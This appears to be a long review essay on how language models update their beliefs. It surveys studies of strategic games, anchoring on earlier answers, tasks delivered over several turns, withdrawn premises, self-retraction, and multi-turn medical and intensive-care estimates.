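*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies games in which a model has to infer something hidden from an opponent's moves. In the simplest game, the opponent is one of two types and plays A or B each round. One type might play A 28 percent of the time and the other 63 percent. Each A is then 2.25 times as likely under the second type, so it should shift the log-odds between the two types by the same amount in round 15 as in round 1.

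The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, which had to name a move without explaining it. The researchers read the models' beliefs with probes, simple formulas trained to predict the opponent's type from a network's internal activity just before it moves. They then compared each change in belief with the correct one, using the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient and its slope. Llama's slope was close to 1 in early rounds, so its updates were about the right size, but it later fell below 1. The slope fell more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first and stated their beliefs in words.

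One possible cause is that the models track the share of moves in which the opponent has played A. The fifteenth move changes that share far less than the second does, though it is equally strong evidence of the opponent's type.

The beliefs also had less effect on the models' moves than they should have. In about 95 percent of games, the best move given the probed belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama usually chose A when A was the better move but was much less reliable when B was, apparently because it favored the letter A. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the models failed to act on what they believed. But Sobotka and colleagues found the same gap using the models' stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did better. Following its stated beliefs would have improved its expected earnings in 8.5 percent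 of games with two possible moves and 28.1 percent of games with three.

### How the findings can all be right

Suppose the agent in the backup example reads the log, immediately becomes 99 percent sure that the disk is full, and never uses the result of its login test. The graph method would correctly record an unused result. If the agent often had to lower its confidence after such large increases, the movement test would also correctly record over-updating.

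The tasks also make different mistakes likely. Akke and colleagues gave their models a table of results, all of the same kind, and asked what to try next, so the results were hard to overlook. The agents in the graph study had to pick out what mattered from file listings, error messages and spectra. In the games, the models received a long series of weak clues about one unchanging fact, so their updates had time to shrink. Updates also shrank in the biochemical tasks, but there they started too large and became more accurate, whereas in the games they started about right and became too small.

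Newer models may account for some of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypotheses more often than the older GPT-4o, and the models in the biochemical study were newer still. But in the games, updates still shrank even with reasoning and a newer model. None of these studies includes the strongest models of December 2026.

When the evidence is decisive, the most serious of these faults is failing to connect the result to the hypothesis, because an agent that only misjudges the strength of the evidence may still reach the right answer.

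### Making agents record what changed their minds

One remedy is to require the agent to make that connection in writing. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a registry in which an agent enters each hypothesis with a starting probability and a reason. The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and for a computed result it must also certify that the method was sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further if it gives a reason.

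An agent running GPT-5.5, with a registry for recording its beliefs, investigated why a computer model of atomic forces favors particular crystal structures. In one case it gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 and marked it as refuted. A second agent with the same model and a planning program, but no registry, spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on recorded belief updates. The comparison rests on three runs of each agent, and the difference is partly built in because only the first agent had a tool for recording beliefs.

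The registry makes updates visible but doesn't ensure that they are correct, because the agent judges its own evidence and chooses the new probability. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported, which could mean that the agent was confident only when confidence was warranted, or that it tested the hypotheses it favored too leniently. How well the protocol works also depends on the model. GPT-5.4-mini left 36 percent of its hypotheses unresolved on average, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

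*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a structured record can improve the answers. Its agent keeps several competing hypotheses, each a diagram of causes and effects with equations attached. It chooses experiments for which the hypotheses predict different outcomes, and writes down each prediction before seeing the result. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the hypothesis and keeps the new version only if it also fits the earlier results. On a test of discovering unfamiliar laws of physics, this method raised GPT-5.5's success rate on the first attempt from 7 to 56 percent, with fewer experiments.

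Zhao and colleagues achieved their gain without changing the model, which suggests that Ríos-García and colleagues were too broad in concluding that better control programs alone could not repair agents' reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues based that conclusion on a comparison of two programs, where the choice of program accounted for only 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success. Both programs were minimal, as they acknowledge, and neither required an agent to say what a result meant for its hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues' agent used written predictions, rival hypotheses, the choice of experiments and the check against earlier results together, so the gain could have come from any of them.

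## Why earlier answers and withdrawn premises keep their pull

An agent that continues from a failed run has its own mistake in its input, as does an assistant that has wrongly blamed the password. If the next answer is also wrong, the earlier mistake may be the cause, or the problem may be hard. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the conversation while keeping the problem the same.

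### The effect of seeing a first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the question, offered advice from another language model, and asked for a final answer. The adviser was fictional. The researchers made its advice agree with the first answer, contradict it, or appear as a blank, and they varied the accuracy they stated for it from 50 to 100 percent. Half of the second prompts showed the model's first answer, and the other half had "xx" in its place.

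When a model's earlier answer is replaced with "xx" in the transcript, the model has no other record of it, so researchers can compare how it responds with and without seeing its answer. This comparison would be impossible with people, who remember what they said. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that answered without reasoning. The researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities, after adjusting them to match how often it was right.

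Gemma changed its answer 13 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent of the time when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 39 and 85 percent. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed roughly one in eight hidden ones. Some of this extra stability is harmless, because Gemma's answers are partly random and it will sometimes switch between two close options on a second try if it can't see the first answer. The effect on confidence is harder to justify. With no advice and the answer hidden, Gemma's final confidence was almost exactly right on average. With the answer visible, it was 21 points too high, although Gemma had received no new information.

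Copying doesn't explain why models stick with earlier answers. In a simpler task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the prompt showed its real answer.

The effect depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33 percent of the time when it was visible and 31 percent when it was hidden. This difference in how Gemma treated the two sources is nearly the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies. Another model's answer is evidence because it may draw on different information, whereas Gemma could work out its own answer again from the question. An outside estimate may still anchor a model in other settings, such as a risk score supplied for a patient in intensive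 care.

Because the researchers controlled exactly what the prompt contained, these experiments establish that showing a model its own earlier answer makes it less likely to change that answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a drive for self-consistency is the reason, but the experiments don't establish this.

### Too much weight on disagreement

Gemma, the same model that held to its own answers, also gave contrary advice too much weight. If an adviser is right 60 percent of the time on a two-way question, its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which should reverse an answer only when initial confidence was below 60 percent. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched even when its initial confidence was much higher.

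| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should have had no effect. Across all accuracy levels, contrary advice lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice raised it about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

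When the first answer was visible and the advice contradicted it, the two errors mostly canceled, and Gemma's final confidence was only 9 points too high on average. A researcher who tested only that condition would have found mild under-updating and missed two larger errors in opposite directions. The errors stop canceling when something changes only one of them, such as attributing the answer to someone else.

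GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to answers they could see. GPT-4o gave too much weight to contrary advice as well, but Kumaran and colleagues could not check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its token probabilities. They suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to defer to others, which is also a common explanation of sycophancy, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

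### When a task arrives in pieces

Laban and colleagues tested models in a setting closer to ordinary use. They split complete instructions into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting might give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

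The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. When the models received an instruction in pieces over the conversation, their scores averaged 39 percent lower than when they received the original instruction at once. As a fresh-context control, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message in a new conversation. Scores then averaged 95 percent of those for the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

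The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Their scores on good runs (the 90th percentile of repeated attempts) fell by 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Making the models' word choices as predictable as possible barely helped, because a small difference in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, declined about as much as the others.

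Laban and colleagues blame early guesses for low scores. In the code and math tasks, models averaged 31 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. The models also seemed to build on their failed attempts instead of discarding them. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than correct programs written from a full instruction. The extra code could be left over from requirements that the model had only assumed, like a leftover caveat in prose.

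Early guesses are correlated with failure but may not cause it. The experiment did not set when the models answered, and they may have guessed early on the problems they were least able to solve. The evidence that the earlier conversation itself hurts performance comes from a different comparison, in which the researchers repeated the user's information in two ways on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
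|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a recap of everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

After a recap, the last message the model receives contains every piece, just as the single message does. The conversation also gives the model more chances to succeed, because it counts as solved once any attempt is correct. The models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than with the single message, so the earlier turns must have hurt their performance. The comparison doesn't show whether the model's own answers or some other feature of a longer conversation caused the drop.

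### Does the model misread what the user wants?

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing the failure to a misunderstanding. It treats an early guess as reasonable for a model trained to be helpful. The simulated user then adds another fact without ever telling the model that its assumptions are wrong. The user may mean that the answer needs to change, but the model proceeds as if the lack of an objection were approval.

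This is plausible, and it could happen in the backup example. A user who pastes a log line without comment might be rejecting the password theory or just supplying detail. But Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user wants. That doesn't fit the fresh-context control, in which models given the same pieces reached 95 percent of the original score. They also say that performance degrades by a constant 60 percent or so in every model, but this seems to be the share that the models kept in Laban's results, not the share they lost.

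Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. They tested it on four of Laban's tasks, with the pieces in a more natural order. The table shows the average of the four task scores.

| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
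| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Rewriting recovered about three-fifths of the loss for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation or a memory system that retrieves facts about the user raised the score by only one to three points, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

The mediator clarifies the request and also keeps the assistant from seeing its own failed attempts, so the result doesn't favor misread intent over the pull of earlier answers as an explanation. Under one set of rules that the system derived from past conversations, the mediator must take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. A better test would delete the assistant's earlier answers and leave the user's messages unchanged.

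### Results on newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated its tests on newer models. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. Liu and colleagues found a larger drop of nearly half for GPT-5.2, but they tested fewer tasks and presented the pieces in a different order.

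*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on the task. It separates the loss in question answering into a part due to rewording and a part due to delivery over several turns. Without a document search, spreading the question over several turns lowered F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one, by an average of only 1.5 points out of 100 across ten models. With a search, rewording the question lowered F1 by 7 to 12 points, and the extra turns recovered some of that loss because the system could search again.

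Laban and colleagues found no drop in performance on translation, where a model can translate each new sentence without changing the earlier ones. They argue that performance drops when each new piece of information changes the whole solution. Troubleshooting is like this because a single log line can overturn a diagnosis.

The most recent figures come from *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models on a user's opening request and follow-ups that depend on it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on the second follow-up. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but its score on opening requests was much lower. These losses are far smaller than Laban's, but the follow-ups are new requests rather than missing pieces of the first one. The grader also isn't given the tool results from earlier requests, so it may mark down a correct answer that reuses them. None of these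 tests covers the strongest models of December 2026.

### Restarting, repairing and retraining

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from the single-message condition, in which the researchers supplied a perfect list of the pieces. They did not test restarting from a list the model wrote after the conversation had gone wrong. The mediator is the closest thing to such a test, and the two-fifths of the loss that it did not recover may reflect errors in the rewritten requests.

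Restarting has another drawback, which Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, point out. It discards the assistant's correct inferences along with the wrong ones, and the assistant may then repeat the mistake. They propose finding the wrong inference and removing only that. Their method, Loci, keeps a list of things the user might want, with a probability for each. When the user rejects a proposal, it scores every earlier inference by adding up the probabilities of the possibilities that the inference ruled out:

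score of an inference = Σ (probability of x), over every possibility x that the inference excludes

Suppose an assistant has inferred that a traveler wants a flight before 6 p.m., with no stops, for under $400, and the traveler rejects its suggestion. Loci might then give a 60 percent probability to nonstop evening flights, 30 percent to earlier flights with a stop, and 10 percent to evening flights with a stop, all under $400. Each inference's score is the probability that it is wrong, which is 0.7 for time, 0.4 for stops and 0 for price. The scores add up to more than 1 because several inferences can be wrong together. Loci drops the inference with the top score if that score is very high, prompts the user to confirm it if the score is moderate, and carries on if the score is low.

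In free-form conversations in four domains, Loci needed 46 to 79 percent fewer extra turns than the best competing method to recover from a failure. It requires a starting list of possibilities, such as a short list of likely causes for a failed backup, and many conversations have no such list.

Training can also reduce or eliminate the weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduces Laban's effect, with performance drops of at least 31 percent, then has models train themselves to perform as well over several turns as with a single message. This recovered 75 to 100 percent of the loss, and all but the smallest model kept their single-message performance. The loss is therefore not inherent to how these models process a conversation, but the results don't show which part of the conversation caused it.

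### When the user takes back a premise

In Laban's conversations, each message adds information. Other tests change the premises behind a conclusion the model has already reached. Park and colleagues describe Belief-R, an early example from 2024, as testing both whether models revise a conclusion and whether they maintain it when new premises arrive. Their own study tests both abilities when support for a conclusion is withdrawn.

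In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the candidate with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right answer because B has the highest score. In the other version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

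Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all got the first question right. After the premise was withdrawn, models answering directly were correct 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should stay the same. Writing a brief reason first raised accuracy to 74.5 percent when the answer should stay the same and left it almost unchanged, at 91.8 percent, when the answer should change.

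Average scores hide large differences between models. Qwen3-14B was right every time when the answer should change, but only 17 percent of the time when it should stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, scored 97 and 91 percent, respectively. Qwen3-14B behaves almost as if withdrawing a candidate's priority disqualified the candidate. Some of the written reasons that Park and colleagues examined contain that mistake, comparing only the other two candidates' scores.

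A model that drops a supported answer has failed to update as much as one that repeats a refuted answer, even though it may look flexible. A test with only cases where the answer should change would have given Qwen3-14B a perfect score.

The pattern was similar in two tests of logical inference. In FOLIO, one of them, the models were right 81 percent of the time when the answer should change and 31 percent when it should not. But they had answered only 63 percent of the original FOLIO questions correctly, so some of these errors were not caused by the withdrawal. In a fourth task, which involves tracking a changing situation, models that answered directly were slightly better at keeping answers than at changing them.

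Instructions helped only a little. In cases where the answer should stay the same, telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of 3.2 points over the four tasks, and a general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised it by an average of 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. But models trained only on the priority task gained an average of just 2 to 6 points on the other three. The models may have learned how to handle each kind of puzzle rather than how to reassess evidence in general.

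These models abandoned answers they should have kept, while Gemma kept answers it should have reconsidered, though the earlier answer was in the transcript in both cases. One possible reason is that the withdrawal names the chosen candidate, so a model that gives too much weight to disagreement might treat it as a rejection of that candidate. This is conjecture, but one result suggests that the earlier answer isn't the main cause of the failure in the priority task. When Park and colleagues blocked the last token of the prompt from drawing on the model's first answer, accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same rose by less than one point. Blocking the original evidence instead lowered it by 12 points. Later tokens could still use the blocked material, and the researchers caution against a causal reading.

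### Taking back something that was only implied

Sometimes the user only implied the premise. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who offers to help and hears that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This implies that buying drinks would help, but the implication no longer holds if the person replying adds that Cai must have done it by now. The researchers collected 271 such cases and compared models with human volunteers.

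In cases from real conversations, GPT-5.4 (apparently without its reasoning mode) kept its belief after an irrelevant remark 96 percent of the time. After a remark that canceled the belief, it updated correctly only 32 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people.

The gap between 96 and 32 percent partly reflects different standards. A model passes with an irrelevant remark if its probability stays on the same side of 50 percent, so a model that never moved would always pass. To pass with a canceling remark, it has to recognize the implication first and then lower its probability. Many models failed at the first step. Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning, lowered its probability after 84 percent of the canceling remarks, close to the human figure of 92 percent, but met both requirements in only 40 percent of cases. The researchers also estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten sampled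 answers, which is too few to detect a small change.

The models did better when the cancellation was stated outright, in words such as "I'm not saying that you could help", but they still made mistakes. Missing the hint is therefore only part of the problem. In the backup example, "I logged in by hand just now" hints at what "the password has not expired" states outright.

### What happens to replaced information inside the model

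A model may repeat outdated information because it never encoded the update, or because it encoded both versions and uses the wrong one. To distinguish these cases, Dokme and Heck tested eight open models on conversations in which a customer changes a detail of a booking. They trained simple formulas to read the old and new details from the models' internal activity.

After the change, the formulas could still identify the old detail at the place where the customer first gave it with 87 to 90 percent accuracy, and the new detail at its own place with 89 to 94 percent accuracy. Chance was 50 percent. The old detail remains readable because later text cannot alter what the model computed earlier, but that doesn't mean it affects what the model does.

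The researchers therefore replaced the model's internal record of one detail with that of another. The model then produced the substituted detail in 58 to 67 percent of cases, up from about 10 percent. The researchers also built pairs of conversations that were identical except for a closing remark, which either left the first detail in force or replaced it. Hiding the first detail lowered the model's preference for it by an average of 14.7 units of log-probability if it was still in force, and by 6.3 units if it had been replaced. Some drop is inevitable in both cases, because a model is unlikely to produce a detail that is hidden from it. The difference between the two drops shows that the models take account of a replacement, but only in part.

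The effect of a replacement can also fade. Immediately after the change, all eight models relied more on the place where the customer gave the new detail than on the place where the customer gave the old one. Four turns later, four models relied about equally on both places, and the other four relied more on the old one. Similarly, an assistant that accepts the full-disk explanation when the log line arrives might return to the password explanation a few messages later, though the comparison is imperfect because a customer's change of mind is an instruction, not evidence about a cause.

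Larger models handled replacements better. In another set of matched pairs, the correct detail depended on a final cue, and a model passed a pair only if it got both versions right. Llama 70B passed 72 percent of the pairs and Qwen 7B passed 3 percent. Guessing would pass 25 percent, so Qwen 7B must usually have chosen the same detail regardless of the cue.

A model may fail to use a detail even when its internal activity indicates that the detail applies. Qwen 7B left 687 required details out of its database searches. In 197 of these cases, its internal activity indicated that the detail mattered and did not favor a wrong value. It favored a wrong value in only 38 cases. A program that used such internal signals to correct the searches of five models raised the share of exactly right searches from 32 to 62 percent, so much of the necessary information was already in the models.

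### When a model takes back its own mistake

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied what makes a model retract a wrong answer unprompted. They gave small models a question and a wrong answer the model had previously produced, then let it continue writing. In one example, the question asks for a politician born in New York City, and the wrong answer is Hillary Clinton. They used only cases where the model gave facts that contradicted the answer when asked separately, such as a different birthplace. The models knew enough to reject these answers but retracted at most about a quarter of them.

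The researchers then used unrelated questions to train a formula that estimates, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treats an answer as correct. When applied to the models' own wrong answers, the formula was poor at identifying whether an answer was right but good at predicting whether the model would retract it. The models usually stood by a wrong answer because their internal state at that moment represented it as true, not because they had detected the error and left it out of their response.

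To test whether this internal belief causes retraction, Yang and Jia altered it at the last token of the answer. Pushing it toward "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 percent of all their answers, including correct ones. Pushing it toward "correct" reduced retraction almost to zero. One reason is that a model tends to stop writing when it treats its answer as correct. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after the answer 74 percent of the time. After the push toward "incorrect", it almost never stopped there and instead added facts, such as a birthplace, that could expose the mistake.

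These experiments are good evidence that internal belief controls retraction in small models that don't reason before answering. They don't explain why a model holds the wrong belief while answering, even though it gives the right facts in a fresh conversation. Writing the answer may itself make the model treat it as true, as Kumaran's results would suggest, but Yang and Jia did not test that.

The study excluded reasoning models because they often retract statements, with phrases such as "Wait, no". Most leading models of late 2026 can reason in this way, so they have more chances to catch an error before the user sees it. But o3, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking could too, and all three still lost more than a third of their performance when a task was split across several turns. Correcting errors while working on a reply evidently doesn't ensure that a model will correct the answers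 it gave in earlier turns.

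## How models revise a diagnosis as the case unfolds

Medical exam questions are useful for studying how models correct an earlier answer, because researchers can reveal a case in pieces and already know which diagnosis the full case supports. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models this way on 1,035 cases. Their benchmark, MINT, splits each case into about nine short messages containing details such as the patient's age, the main complaint, the examination findings and the test results.

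In one version, the model sees the question and the answer options first. It is told to wait until it has enough information, and it may change its answer after any later message. In another version, the same messages arrive in the same order but the question comes last, so the model has no earlier answer to keep. As a fresh-context control, the model also receives each whole case in a single message.

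On 600 cases from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5 percent of the time. Its final answer was right 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent when it saw the whole case at once, so answering early barely reduced its final accuracy.

### Which models correct themselves

Fang and colleagues report that commercial models changed from a wrong answer to a right one up to 10.6 times as often as the reverse. This ratio is hard to interpret because it depends on how many first answers were wrong. The last two columns of the table give more informative figures, calculated from the published MedQA results. They show the share of wrong first answers that each model corrected and the share of right first answers that it changed to wrong ones.

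| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Right when the question came last | Right with everything at once | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 85% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 94.1% | 50% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 80% | 6% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% | 56% | 11% |
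| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 15% | 44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 46.5% | 26% | 62% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% | 67.9% | 3% | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected only half of its wrong first answers, but that is close to the most it could have corrected, because it had few wrong first answers and gets about 6 percent of the cases wrong even when given all the information at once. In cases with nine turns, it first answered at turn 6.5 on average, compared with turn 3.7 for GPT-5-mini. Waiting longer also meant that it never answered 22 percent of the MedQA cases, which the first two columns leave out.

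The three small models at the bottom of the table never recovered, for different reasons. MedGemma-1.5-4B usually answered in the first turn or two and then changed its answer in only 8 percent of cases, although it could solve two-thirds of the cases when given all the information at once. This is the closest match in MINT to a physician's premature closure. OLMo-2-7B changed its answer in 93 percent of cases and ended up no more accurate than it began. Qwen2.5-3B gave up right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. Only MedGemma clung to its first diagnosis, a difference that a researcher might miss by looking only at the final scores.

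The version with the question last helps to measure how much answering early lowers accuracy. GPT-5-mini did equally well either way. When they could answer early, Med42-v2-70B, a model with extra training on medical text, was 11 points less accurate, and MedGemma-1.5-4B was 25 points less accurate. Part of the gap may reflect how well a small model follows instructions to wait, answer or change its answer over many turns.

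GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20b are reasoning models, which may have helped them, but they are also more capable than the small models. Fang and colleagues did not compare the same model with and without reasoning.

GPT-5-mini's recovery is surprising given Laban's results, in which even strong reasoning models lost much of their accuracy when a task arrived in pieces. The task's format may explain the difference. In MINT, a revised answer is a single letter, so the model has no old program or document to repair. The prompt also offers "change" as one of three actions at every turn, whereas a user who pastes a log line into a chat rarely asks the model to reconsider its answer.

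Models correct a wrong answer less readily when the error wasn't caused by missing information. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) takes panels of medical models that have all agreed on an answer, shows them evidence against it, and tells them not to change unless the evidence warrants it. The panels dropped a wrong consensus only 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 percent for a correct one. These panels had already seen the full question when they agreed, whereas many of GPT-5-mini's mistakes in MINT came from answering with half the case missing.

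### What makes a model answer early

More than 55 percent of first answers in MINT came within two turns, though this figure seems to describe GPT-5-mini alone. It covers conversations of 4 to 16 turns, so two turns are half of the shortest ones. Med42-v2-70B answered 99.9 percent of cases after seeing only the question and the options, before any details about the patient.

Laboratory results appeared to prompt many of GPT-5-mini's first answers. Fang and colleagues placed the lab results at turn 2, 5 or 10 of ten-turn cases. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer as soon as it saw them in 75 percent of cases when they came at turn 2, 14 percent at turn 5, and 8 percent at turn 10. By turn 10 the model had usually answered already, so the fall doesn't mean that late results are less likely to prompt an answer. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases.

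Fang and colleagues advise withholding lab results until later turns, which they say prevents a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3 points. That number matches the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on its first answers and its accuracy when the question came last. The lab results came late in both conditions, so the gap reflects the timing of the question, not of the results. In a larger set of 249 cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right about 77 percent of the time wherever the lab results appeared. This evidence gives little reason to withhold a test result from a model that can revise its answer.

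### When a model sees its own earlier estimate

A patient's condition changes in intensive care, so an estimate that was right in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, whereas an exam case has one correct diagnosis throughout. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated the risk that each patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. It made each estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment added.

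Showing the main model, Qwen3-8B, the previous assessment increased its error in 46 percent of cases and reduced it in 30 percent. Its average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Average error also rose in the seven other open models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, though the smallest increase was 0.4 points.

This comparison doesn't show that the model stuck to its previous assessment. That assessment also raised Qwen3-8B's estimates by 9.5 points on average. In at least half of the cases, the patient did not need a ventilator within a day, so a general upward shift would by itself do more harm than good.

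A second experiment isolated the effect of the earlier number. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and told the model, without giving reasons, that its previous estimate had been 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Raising this number from 10 to 90 percent raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. When they repeated the experiment for the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the effect was 24 points. The ventilator estimates were off by 59 points on average when the invented number was misleading, compared with 33 points when it pointed toward the correct answer.

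The model's estimate should hardly have moved. The data in each prompt covered the previous 24 hours, which on the first day means everything since admission, so a genuine earlier estimate would have drawn on part of the same data. If the earlier estimate had instead summarized information that the model could not otherwise see, a shift of more than 26 points might have been correct, because prior probabilities of 10 and 90 percent differ by a factor of 81 in odds.

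Zeng and Zhang next held the earlier assessment fixed and invented new readings that were worse or better than the patient's last ones by equal amounts. The strongest version changed the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, blood oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and the flow of extra oxygen by 4 liters a minute. Qwen3-8B nearly always moved its estimate in the right direction, and moved it further when the readings changed more. When told there were no new readings, the model kept its estimate the same. But strong worsening raised its estimate by 45 points on average, while strong improvement lowered it by only 26.

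Some of this difference comes from the limits of the scale, since an estimate of 30 percent can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available in that direction:

response to worsening = rise in estimate / (100 − earlier estimate)

response to improvement = fall in estimate / earlier estimate

By this measure, the model responded slightly more to subtle improvement than to subtle worsening. With strong evidence, it still responded more to worsening, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible response.

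The matched improvements and declines may not have been equally strong evidence, however. A patient with a saturation of 97 percent can lose seven points but gain only three, and one who needs no extra oxygen can't need less. Because the researchers kept the readings within physiological limits, many of the improvements must have been smaller than the corresponding declines. A smaller update in response to the improvements would then have been at least partly correct.

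### Letting the measurements decide

Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Zeng and Zhang either told the model to judge the current data before looking at its earlier assessment, or warned it that the assessment might be inaccurate or out of date. Each instruction reduced the earlier estimate's influence by a little over one point, but neither made the new estimates more accurate, and the warning made them slightly less accurate.

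Their own remedy, Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update, uses the earlier assessment only when the patient's measurements support the change it causes. The model first makes one estimate with its earlier assessment and one without. A fixed rule then compares seven measurements, such as oxygen saturation and the acidity of the blood, with those from the previous check. Each measurement scores +1 if it is clearly worse, −1 if it is clearly better, and 0 otherwise. The final estimate is

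estimate without history + w × (estimate with history − estimate without history)

Here w is 1 if the total score has the same sign as the difference in parentheses and its absolute value is at least some threshold, such as 2. Otherwise w is 0. Suppose the model estimates a 40 percent risk without its earlier assessment and 55 percent with it. If saturation has fallen and the flow of extra oxygen has risen, the score is 2 and the rule keeps 55 percent. If only saturation has fallen, the rule returns to 40 percent.

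With a threshold of 2, 47 percent of the revisions that changed accuracy made the estimate worse, down from 60 percent. When the researchers kept the same number of revisions at random, the share stayed at about 60 percent, so the rule did select better revisions. But it kept the version with history for only 5.6 percent of predictions, and average error was no lower than when the model never saw its earlier assessment. For this task, leaving the assessment out of the prompt would be simpler.

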